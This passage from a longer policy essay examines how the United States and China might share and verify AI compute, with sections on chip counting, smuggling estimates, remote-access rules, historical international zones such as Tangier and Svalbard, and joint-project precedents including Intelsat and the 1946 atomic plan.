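The equal split makes much more sense with the joint laboratory than without it. If both countries run the same model with the same methods, equal numbers of chips remain roughly equal in practice. Otherwise they would have to keep renegotiating their shares using figures that neither could check.

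### What to count

The drafters of a treaty could count chips, operations, electricity or output.

| Unit | How inspectors would measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | factory and shipping records | an old chip counts as much as a new one |
| Operations per second | number of chips times the maker's specification | leaves out memory, networks and software |
| Electricity | meters at each site | newer chips do more with the same power |
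| Output | the operators' usage logs | two answers of equal length can differ enormously in value |

The unit of computing power in American export law is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The January 2025 export rule capped most countries at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The same cap would have allowed about 22,000 B200s or 14,600 of the still newer B300s, based on the ratings in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

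Even two ways of counting operations can give different results. Under TPP, a B300 counts as 3.4 H100s because it is especially fast at 4-bit operations. Epoch AI's H100-equivalent uses 8-bit operations, so a B300 counts as only about 2.3 H100s by Nvidia's specifications. A state with many B300s would argue for the 8-bit unit because it makes the state's holdings look about a third smaller.

Any threshold also invites evasion, as with the cruisers. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, did not count towards the 2025 caps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* relays a report that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to replace AI chips they could not get. These cards are mostly good for simpler tasks, but a treaty would still have to count them.

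The parties ultimately care about output, but it is the hardest of the four to compare. ChinaTalk estimates that perhaps 300 million casual users of AI in China, each generating about 1,000 tokens a day, need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents in total. A single research project could use more computing power than all of these users combined.

Counting operations at one fixed precision is probably the least bad way to measure each party's share of computing power, with electricity use as a cross-check. The parties would need to revise the list of chips and their ratings at least once a year.

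### Who would have to give up what

Equal shares would be a large change from the current distribution. By Epoch AI's customs count, the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has about 10%. That count includes both training and inference, but there is no good public figure for inference alone. If the United States transferred chips to China until their shares were equal, each would have 41%, and the United States would lose 43% of its current compute.

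Dividing new chips would be a less painful way to reach parity. Suppose the world's stock of computing power again grows 2.6-fold in a year, nobody retires any chips, and all other countries keep 18% of the new supply. The United States and China would have equal computing power by the end of the year if China got 60% of the new supply and the United States got 22%. American computing power would still grow by almost half. But the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, so American companies would have to give up most of the chips they expected to buy. Hughes made a similar sacrifice in 1921, when he scrapped ships that would have given the United States the strongest navy in the world.

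Unlike Japan, which built its own battleships, China could not supply its own share. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output will fall to about 2% of Nvidia's in computing power by 2027, even under very aggressive assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make. To reach parity, China would therefore need chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwanese factories. Washington could stop those deliveries at any time, which raises the commitment problem again.

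Beijing might not want a share on those terms. When Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

American law already contains a fixed ratio, though a very limited one. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a January 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set conditions for selling certain chips to China. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. If 600,000 units of a chip are shipped to US customers, up to 300,000 can be shipped to China and Macau.

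The ratio is a ceiling that applies to each product separately, so China's allowance for a chip stops growing when American buyers move on to a newer one. Sales have been far below this ceiling. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips entered mainland China in the first eleven months after Washington allowed the sales.

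Congress would probably resist anything close to parity. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

### How inspectors could check the shares

Production records are the best place for inspectors to start, because so few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could compare TSMC's records of how many chips it makes with memory makers' records of how much fast memory they sell. This would work less well for chips made in China, unless the Chinese government gave inspectors access to its factories' records.

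Trade records can also show signs of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

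Inspectors can then count the machines on site. Nvidia did this in late 2025 with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had imported at least 136,000 of its chips. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies any smuggling. A foreign inspectorate would probably have even more trouble counting the chips than the company that sold them.

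People can also fool inspectors. In a criminal case brought in March 2026, American prosecutors allege that smugglers set up replica servers to deceive auditors. The smugglers allegedly moved identification labels onto the replicas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. Inspectors would therefore need to switch machines on and verify the chips' identities electronically.

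Satellite images and power data help find large sites and catch implausible claims. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald calculates that they would need over 100 megawatts, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity. Small sites are much harder to spot. The chips in a cluster of 760 H100s draw only about half a megawatt, and the cluster could fit into an ordinary building.

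The last method is to check the chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that passes this test could be across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, but not in China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away.

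A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The check also works only if nobody has extracted the chip's secret key, and it cannot identify who is using the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia now requires tracking software from Southeast Asian firms that want to become its official cloud partners. China would be wary of such software within its borders. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's H20 chip had a "backdoor" that could track it or shut it down.

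### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In the earliest well-known estimate, CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a total of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI reached its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by combining two simulations. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers diverted from legal buyers, according to indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI reduces that figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected cases, assuming that reporters and police find about a quarter of all smuggling. The result is about 530,000. The second simulation estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells,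 and gives about 700,000.

The detection rate is the least certain number here. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on research into tax evasion. The second simulation also uses assumptions from the CNAS estimate, so the agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than it looks.

The largest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which models the production and destination of AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the firm estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. If that figure counts only the power used by the chips themselves, it equals about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. The B200s would have more computing power, about 3.4 million H100-equivalents compared with 2.1 million for the H200s. SemiAnalysis has not published its conversion or the mix of chips, so the estimate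 is hard to compare with the others.

Documented cases are much smaller. A September 2026 study by the research group C4ADS used public documents and trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*.

| Source | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | extrapolation from known cases |
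| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | alleged diversions combined with black-market sales |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | over $3 billion of chips through Malaysia | gap between two countries' customs data |
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | "recent years" | over 1.5 gigawatts | model of chip production and destinations |
| C4ADS, in Diario TI | 2023–2025 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | shipments found in trade records |

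Epoch AI's range is the most useful for a treaty because Epoch publishes its assumptions. The range implies that China had between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including about 1.2 million that it had imported legally or made itself. An error of that size could matter a great deal if the two sides were supposed to be equal, though it would not hide a Chinese lead today, when American holdings are several times larger.

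Chinese companies now pay smugglers because they cannot buy enough chips legally. A guaranteed share under a treaty would probably remove much of that demand, but a government that wanted a secret reserve would still have a reason to smuggle.

### Whose share a rented chip belongs to

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Suppose a Singaporean company owns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and rents it to a Chinese developer. The chips would count towards Malaysia's share if shares were measured by location, Singapore's if by ownership and China's if by use.

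In November 2026 the United States chose to count computing power by who uses it. BIS released a rule on remote access on the 16th, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s would exceed this limit.

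The rule also covers firms with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever they are registered. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule applies to intermediaries that rent the chips and use them to train or provide models for Chinese companies. So BIS would treat the cluster in Johor as Chinese computing power.

But BIS does not count every chip that way. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States have not been exported. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. An older rule, as BIS now interprets it, treats chips as destined for a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. A site that rented 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese firm would fall below that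 threshold, but it would be renting out more than five times what the new limit allows.

Rented chips make up a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents of compute, according to the Russian site ServerNews. About a million of those are rented abroad, so a count by location would give China only 3.6 million. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also puts rentals at about a fifth of the total, but at a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It estimates that each tenth of this rented compute that the rule actually blocks would set China's frontier compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

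Rented compute can also pass from one country's customers to another's without anyone moving a chip. Soon after BIS announced the rule, Asian data centres began offering American customers capacity meant for Chinese ones, according to the head of a compute exchange quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The hourly rental price of a B300 fell 7% from the end of October. If a treaty counted chips by who used them, these chips would have moved from China's share to America's within weeks. Inspectors would have to count hours of use over a year instead of taking a single inventory.

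A rented chip is also worth less to a state than one on its own territory, because someone else can cut off access to it. The new rule gives data centres that already supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence to continue. Chips installed before the rule can also need authorisation if their users change (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

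The rule may not last. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has legal authority for every part of its new position. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

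In treaty talks, Washington would presumably want chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to count against China's share, while Beijing would not want to give up part of its share for chips that Washington could take away. One compromise would be to set both a maximum and a guaranteed minimum for each country. All chips used by Chinese companies, wherever they are, would count towards China's maximum, but only chips in China would count towards its minimum. The same rules would apply to the United States.

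Inspectors could check compliance with the maximum only if they knew who was using each data centre. The November rule already pushes foreign data centres to collect some of this information, since a supplier must assume the worst about a site if its operator will not disclose its customers and their owners. A treaty could use the same records, but American and Chinese companies would have to show their customer lists to the other country's inspectors.

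## International zones for AI research and data centres

Inspecting the most important data centres would be easier if no single power controlled the land they stood on. Three places provide different legal precedents. Several powers governed Tangier jointly. Norway governs Svalbard but must give citizens of the other treaty parties equal economic rights. In Antarctica, the treaty parties have agreed to leave territorial claims unsettled.

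### Tangier under joint rule

Tangier is a Moroccan port at the entrance to the Strait of Gibraltar. France and Spain, which split Morocco into two protectorates in 1912, both wanted the city. Britain held Gibraltar, across the strait, and wanted to keep Tangier neutral. In 1923 the three countries signed a convention that turned Tangier and its surroundings, an area of 382 square kilometres, into a zone with no soldiers and almost no taxes. The zone began operating in June 1925.

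The sultan of Morocco remained the nominal sovereign of the Tangier International Zone. An assembly of foreign and Moroccan members made the laws, and a committee of the powers' consuls could veto them. The sultan's representative chose the nine Moroccan members, and because the sultan was under French protection, France usually got its way. A Spaniard generally ran the city police, and a Belgian captain ran the gendarmerie. Judges from several countries sat on a mixed court. The United States did not join the arrangement and kept its own consular court for Americans.

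On 14 June 1940, the day Paris fell to the Germans, about 4,000 troops from Spanish Morocco occupied the Tangier zone. They met no resistance because the convention had left the zone without forces to defend it. Spain annexed Tangier to its protectorate that November and left only in October 1945, after the Allies had won the war.

Spain had also been able to hurt the zone without soldiers, because it controlled all the land around it. Its officials discouraged trade with the city, whose share of Morocco's imports fell from 19% in 1906 to 4% in 1929. Tangier recovered after the war as a tax haven. By 1950 it had 85 banks, which needed no licence and published no accounts, and some managers did not know who owned their bank. If several governments supervised an AI zone this loosely, people could easily rent chips there anonymously.

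Joint rule ended when Morocco became independent in 1956. The foreign minister was willing to negotiate with the powers about ending the zone, but not about what would replace it. The king let the city keep its tax privileges in 1957, then cancelled them two years later with six months' notice.

### Svalbard under one sovereign

Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago north of Norway, nearly became an international zone like Tangier. *The Svalbard Treaty and Norwegian Sovereignty* (Jensen, 2020) describes a 1910 plan under which the islands would have belonged to no state, and Norway, Sweden and Russia would have taken turns chairing a commission to run them. Germany demanded more influence, Russia refused, and the United States disliked leaving the islands to the three chairing countries. The talks had gone on for four years when the First World War broke out. In 1919 Norway told the Paris peace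 conference that the difficulties of an international administration were insurmountable, and asked to be given the islands.

*The Svalbard Treaty* (1920) recognises Norway's "full and absolute sovereignty" over the islands, subject to conditions. Citizens of every party may enter and do business there on equal terms. Norway may not grant monopolies or collect more tax than the islands' administration needs. It may not build naval bases or fortifications, and nobody may use the islands for war. Running Svalbard costs Norway far more than the islands bring in.

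Norway also polices Svalbard, and for a long time it did so cautiously. People in the Soviet mining settlements had little respect for Norwegian law, according to the Svalbard Museum. In 1978, a dispute over a Soviet facility at Kapp Heer grew worse when a mobile radar appeared there.

Norway now acts more firmly on Svalbard. On 2 September 2026 it arrested a Russian state-owned ship at Barentsburg, the main Russian settlement there, over a legal dispute between Ukraine and Russia (Mosebach 2026, *Svalbard er norsk, men ikke som resten av Norge*). Jensen's view is that the treaty gives foreigners equal treatment, "not immunity from Norwegian law enforcement" (quoted in Bye 2026, *Russian Ship Arrested on Svalbard*).

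The Svalbard Treaty's ban on warlike use failed in the Second World War. Allied troops evacuated the islands in 1941, German weather stations operated there, and German warships shelled the settlements in 1943. In November 1944, with Soviet troops in northern Norway, Soviet foreign minister Molotov proposed that Norway hand over Bear Island, Svalbard's southernmost island, and annul the treaty, according to ArcticToday's *Russia on Svalbard*.

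In April 1945, a Norwegian draft called Spitsbergen's neutral status impracticable and offered the Soviet Union joint defence of the islands, with equal say over forces and costs, according to an American telegram, *The Ambassador in Norway (Osborne) to the Secretary of State* (Osborne, 1945). Moscow had not answered by July. In January 1947, the Soviet government argued that the Spitsbergen treaty was invalid because Italy and Japan had signed it, as the Press Association reported in *Russian Interest in Spitzbergen*. Norway's parliament rejected joint defence the next month, and the treaty has survived.

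Companies came to Svalbard for coal and fish, but governments care more about its location. Norway closed its last coal mine there in 2025, but Russia is expanding its presence. *Putin Orders Development of Russian Settlements on NATO Territory* (Percival, 2026) reports a Russian decree of 26 November 2026 on the long-term development of the Russian-run settlements, whose population has risen by more than 40% since January 2025. Norwegian intelligence sees signs that Moscow wants Barentsburg to depend less on Norwegian supplies and transport, according to *Norway says Russia, China seek to up presence on Svalbard* (AFP, 2026).

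The dispute over research rights on Svalbard would matter a great deal for an AI zone. The Svalbard Treaty grants equal rights in mining, commerce and industry but does not mention research. Norway therefore sets its own conditions for scientists, while China maintains that equal treatment covers research too. Drafters of an AI treaty would have to say whether a training run is commerce or research. They would also need a list of the machines on the site. Bouffard (2026), in *Time to Strengthen the 1920 Svalbard Treaty*, proposes a similar registry of technical infrastructure for Svalbard, with inspections that apply equally to everyone.

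### Antarctica with its claims frozen

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) does not require any state to give up its claim or recognise another's, and nothing a state does on the continent while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim. So a state gains no legal advantage by building a base before its rivals do, unlike in Africa, where the rule of effective occupation gave an advantage to whichever state occupied territory first.

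The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Each state with a vote may send inspectors to any station at any time and may fly over it. States must announce their expeditions and stations in advance and make their scientific results freely available. Measures need the approval of every voting state, and a state that joins later has a vote only while it does substantial research in Antarctica.

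Antarctica has no police force. Under the Antarctic Treaty, inspectors and scientists on exchange answer only to their own country's courts. The treaty does not settle who has jurisdiction over everyone else, but in practice states mostly deal with their own nationals. The arrangement survived the 1982 Falklands War between Britain and Argentina, which have rival claims in Antarctica. The fighting stayed north of the treaty area, and both countries remained in the treaty.

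Antarctica's rules have held partly because few people have wanted anything there badly enough to break them. When interest in Antarctic minerals grew, the parties negotiated terms for mining in 1988, dropped them, and agreed in 1991 to ban mining. The ban was fairly easy to accept because no company was mining there. Persia's neutral belt, by contrast, did not last after a British company struck oil in it. An AI zone would contain some of the most valuable machines and files in the world from its first day, so Antarctica's good record is weak evidence that such a zone would last.

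### The "Island" and what became of it

Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI companies, proposed an AI zone in a Financial Times essay in April 2023. He was alarmed by how fast companies were moving. A researcher had told him that AGI could arrive "from now onwards", according to Al-Sibai's Futurism report on the essay. Under his proposal, trying to build what he called "God-like AI" would be legal only on the "Island", a highly secure site cut off from outside networks. Companies could sell the resulting systems off the Island only after proving them safe.

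The Island need not be an actual island, and Hogarth did not work out whose law would apply there. Each of the three historical arrangements suggests a different answer:

| Model | AI version | Who polices it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangier | several governments run one site through a joint board | a mixed force and mixed courts | a neighbour can occupy the site or cut it off |
| Svalbard | a neutral country hosts the site and treats every party's laboratories equally | the host | the host may take sides |
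| Antarctica | each state runs its own laboratory in an agreed area, open to surprise inspection | each state, for its own staff | inspectors can see the machines but not what the software does |

Building a secure site would be the easier half of the plan, but it would be expensive because the Island would have no customers to pay for its chips until its systems passed the safety test.

The ban everywhere else is much harder. The United States and China would have to shut down their own companies' frontier projects and trust each other to have done so. Inspectors would then have to find anyone who carried on in secret, even as the compute needed to reach the same result fell every year.

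No government has publicly adopted the Island proposal. Two months after the essay appeared, the British government put Hogarth in charge of a new AI taskforce, which became the institute now called AISI. AISI tests models that companies build in their own data centres and has no power to confine the research to one place.

Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium with a similar monopoly on advanced AI research. No government has sponsored it either. In January 2024 Switzerland launched a more modest scheme, the International Computation and AI Network. It gives researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers for development projects but imposes no restrictions.

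### Data embassies

A few states already keep computers abroad under their own legal control. Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered a large wave of cyberattacks in 2007, wanted copies of its essential records somewhere an invader could not reach. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep the copies in a data centre there. The Vienna Convention protects embassies but was not written for server rooms, so the two governments had to agree on similar protections. Luxembourg's officials may not seize what is in the rooms or enter them without Estonia's permission. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021.

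Estonia gets a backup that it controls, so its government could keep working even if it lost its territory. Luxembourg gets rent and a reputation as a safe place for other countries' data. Neither gives up much, because Estonia keeps the originals at home and Luxembourg has little use for records such as Estonia's land register.

Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data in its data centres stay under the law of the customers' own countries. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would go further. It would allow a foreign government to have a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia for its own use, under an agreement between the two states, or a private operator to run one under a foreign country's law.

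An AI data embassy would have the same legal protection as Estonia's data embassy, but its host would have much more to gain by breaking the agreement. Estonia's records are valuable mainly to Estonia, while advanced chips and a frontier model would be valuable to anyone.

### American conditions in the Gulf

By contrast, the large new data centres in the Gulf are under the host country's law, and the United States controls them through conditions on the chips. When the United States agreed in May 2025 to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, press reports said that about a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE promised to do more to prevent chips from being passed on to others, and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own.

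In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided that both met security and reporting requirements. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

The host gets chips it could not buy elsewhere, tenants that pay for its cheap energy, and a reason for the United States to care about its security. The United States gets electricity and building land for its companies, Gulf investment in data centres at home, and a customer that has turned away from Huawei. It also keeps leverage over the host because it can refuse further chip shipments.

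The Gulf sites are not neutral. Svalbard's treaty requires equal access for all its parties, while the American conditions on the Gulf sites are largely meant to keep Chinese companies out. The Gulf deals show that a state will accept foreign rules about who may use a data centre on its soil if it gets enough in return, but no Gulf deal has tested whether a state could persuade Washington and Beijing to accept the same rules.

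### Who could cut off or seize a zone

Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. But remote places are short of the electricity and reliable network links that a data centre needs. Longyearbyen, Svalbard's main town, runs on a few megawatts of mostly diesel power, while a large AI data centre draws hundreds. In January 2022, one of the two fibre-optic cables between Svalbard and the mainland was damaged. Police suspected human activity but could not prove who was responsible.

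A zone closer to cities and power stations would depend on a neighbour for electricity, as Tangier depended on Spain for trade. Any zone would get its chips from a handful of outside companies, and would soon fall behind without new deliveries every year. It would also need replacement parts, security updates and visas for its staff. The United States could probably shut down a neutral zone by cutting off supplies, without sending anyone there, but China could not.

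The host country could take control most easily, by sending in the police. Neither joint ownership nor a clause making the building inviolable would stop them. The owners could refuse to repair or update the chips, but those already installed would probably work for several more years. A host would therefore gain most by seizing the site just after a large delivery of chips, or when a new model was nearly finished. Shut-off switches in the chips would make the site less valuable to seize, and a joint project could spread its data centres among several members so that no single country hosted them all.

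Hosts also have a reason not to interfere with foreign data centres. Luxembourg would lose its business storing foreign data if it opened Estonia's server room, and the UAE would lose its chip supply if it interfered with a data centre it hosts. The prospect of such losses deters a host as long as it expects to need future deliveries. If a model in the data centre could give whoever held it a decisive advantage, the host might not care about losing a supplier.

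War would endanger a data centre even if its host country were honest. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Conditions on chip exports could not protect against such attacks. A treaty might give all the great powers a stake in a neutral site, making each less willing to bomb it. But a power that expected to lose control of the site would have less reason to hold back.

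### Getting the weights out

Model weights are harder to keep inside a zone than chips, which have to leave through the gate. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The site could slow any copying of its model by limiting how much data leaves over its network. Serving ChinaTalk's 300 million casual users, who generate about 1,000 tokens a day each at roughly four bytes a token, would require a link of about 110 megabits per second if demand were spread evenly over the day. That link could carry out the whole model in about 20 hours. A research site without customers could use a much slower link. At one megabit per second, it could still send some 30,000 tokens of text every second, but copying the model would take about three months.

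Network limits suit the Island better than a commercial zone, since research results are much smaller than the models that produce them. But these limits would not stop researchers from carrying out a drive or remembering what they learned when they go home. An international staff would also give every member government people inside the facility. Guards would have to search employees of the states that paid the guards' wages, and a single successful theft would let one of those states continue the work at home.

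A much smaller neutral site would avoid some of these problems. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. A developer would have to show inspectors a record of the training run that accounts for those snapshots, and inspectors could check it by repeating parts of the run on a cluster both sides trust. This cluster would need only a small part of the original compute, so a host would gain few chips by seizing it. But it would still have to handle samples of each side's training data, code and weights, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to believe that nobody could copy them there.

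## One project owned by several states

A trusted cluster for checking training runs would still leave each government with its own models. Some writers instead want several states to jointly own a single project and the models it produces. One useful precedent is the United States' 1946 proposal for an international body to own all dangerous work on atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Another is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 and which built a global network of communications satellites without the Soviet Union.

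### An international owner for atomic energy

The 1946 proposal came from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The consultants included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate every plant that could make material for bombs, and take over research on atomic explosives.

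The consultants wanted to centralise no more than security required, so states and companies would keep the safer work, such as research reactors and, later, some power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be very hard to use in a bomb.

The consultants chose ownership because they did not think inspections alone would work. If every state could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine was for. Giving only the Authority the right to mine it would make any other mine a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also do advanced research, so its inspectors would understand what they were looking at. The consultants expected good scientists to prefer working there to working for an agency that only did policing.

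A host country could still seize the plants on its soil, and the consultants did not expect a token UN guard to stop its army. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one state seized its plants, the others would have similar ones at home. The seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that the state would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

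This defence would work only partly for AI. If every member had a copy of the joint model, a state that seized its local data centre would gain no model that the others lacked. But the seized chips would probably work the same day, so the other members would not have a year to respond. Forbidden data centres would also be harder to identify than forbidden uranium mines. Under the 1946 plan, any uranium mine outside the Authority was suspect, but a building full of chips has many lawful uses.

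Denaturing later turned out to be a weak safeguard for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. A joint AI project that handed out restricted versions of its models would have a similar problem, because people who hold a model's weights can often remove its restrictions.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch had weakened the demand that the Authority own the mines and added punishments for states that broke the rules. He had also barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape punishment. Acheson thought this last change was a mistake, because a great power ready to break the treaty would hardly submit to a vote, and the clause gave Moscow an easy reason to object.

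Moscow also objected to the order of the steps. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to let foreign surveyors in and forgo a bomb of its own while the Americans kept theirs. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators in its own country, and the veto would stay.

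Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to go first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin had ordered a crash programme for the bomb before the talks began, so he might have refused any version of the plan.

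The order of steps would be easier to settle for models than it was for bombs, because two governments could exchange files at the same moment without destroying anything. Chips are more like the bombs of 1946, because one side has most of them and would have to give some up.

### Intelsat's votes

Intelsat began when the United States decided to share a satellite communications network it could have built alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and more influence in developing countries, and his officials expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. Two years later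 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

Members contributed capital and received votes according to their expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought gives the initial American share of votes as 60.1%, though 61% fits the other rules better. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. An American share of 61% would then fall to 50.6%, just above its guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, while a share of 60.1% would fall below the minimum, to 49.9%.

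The United States could always block a decision, but to pass fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra votes needed for some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead with only those three allies' support. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

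The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted American dominance partly because the 1964 terms were temporary. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's management of the system by 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems.

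The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, and in 1971 it set up a rival, Intersputnik, with eight other socialist countries. Each Intersputnik member had one vote, but the system stayed small. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade. Its members privatised it in 2001, after cheaper competitors had appeared and the Cold War had ended.

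Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes give its allies real influence over an important technology, but it is weaker evidence that rivals will share one. Armed forces had their own satellite systems, so Intelsat's members did not have to share their most sensitive capability. Separating civilian and military uses would be much harder in an AGI project, because the same model could serve both.

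### Five designs for a joint AI project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the body closest to the Atomic Development Authority. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute limit. The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would refuse to export AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

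MAGIC would work in a highly secure facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore. It would start with narrow systems for science and medicine and would not build more capable general models until it could show that its existing ones were safe. Any state could join and share the benefits, but only vetted researchers could work on the most advanced systems. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

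They acknowledge that they would also have to keep lowering the limit. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, after a bit less than three years a run within the limit could produce a model as good as GPT-4.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory for the United States and China only. It would merge a leading company from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, under a name like "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, so that it could buy more compute than any competitor. It would train one base model and then fine-tune a separate version for each country to suit its politics and values. Goldstein and Salib do not propose to ban other laboratories. They expect the joint one to stay ahead because it would have the best staff and the most chips. (They would also split inference compute about equally, as described under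 fixed shares.)

They do not say how the two owners would make decisions. If each had half the votes, either could block anything, including the next training run.

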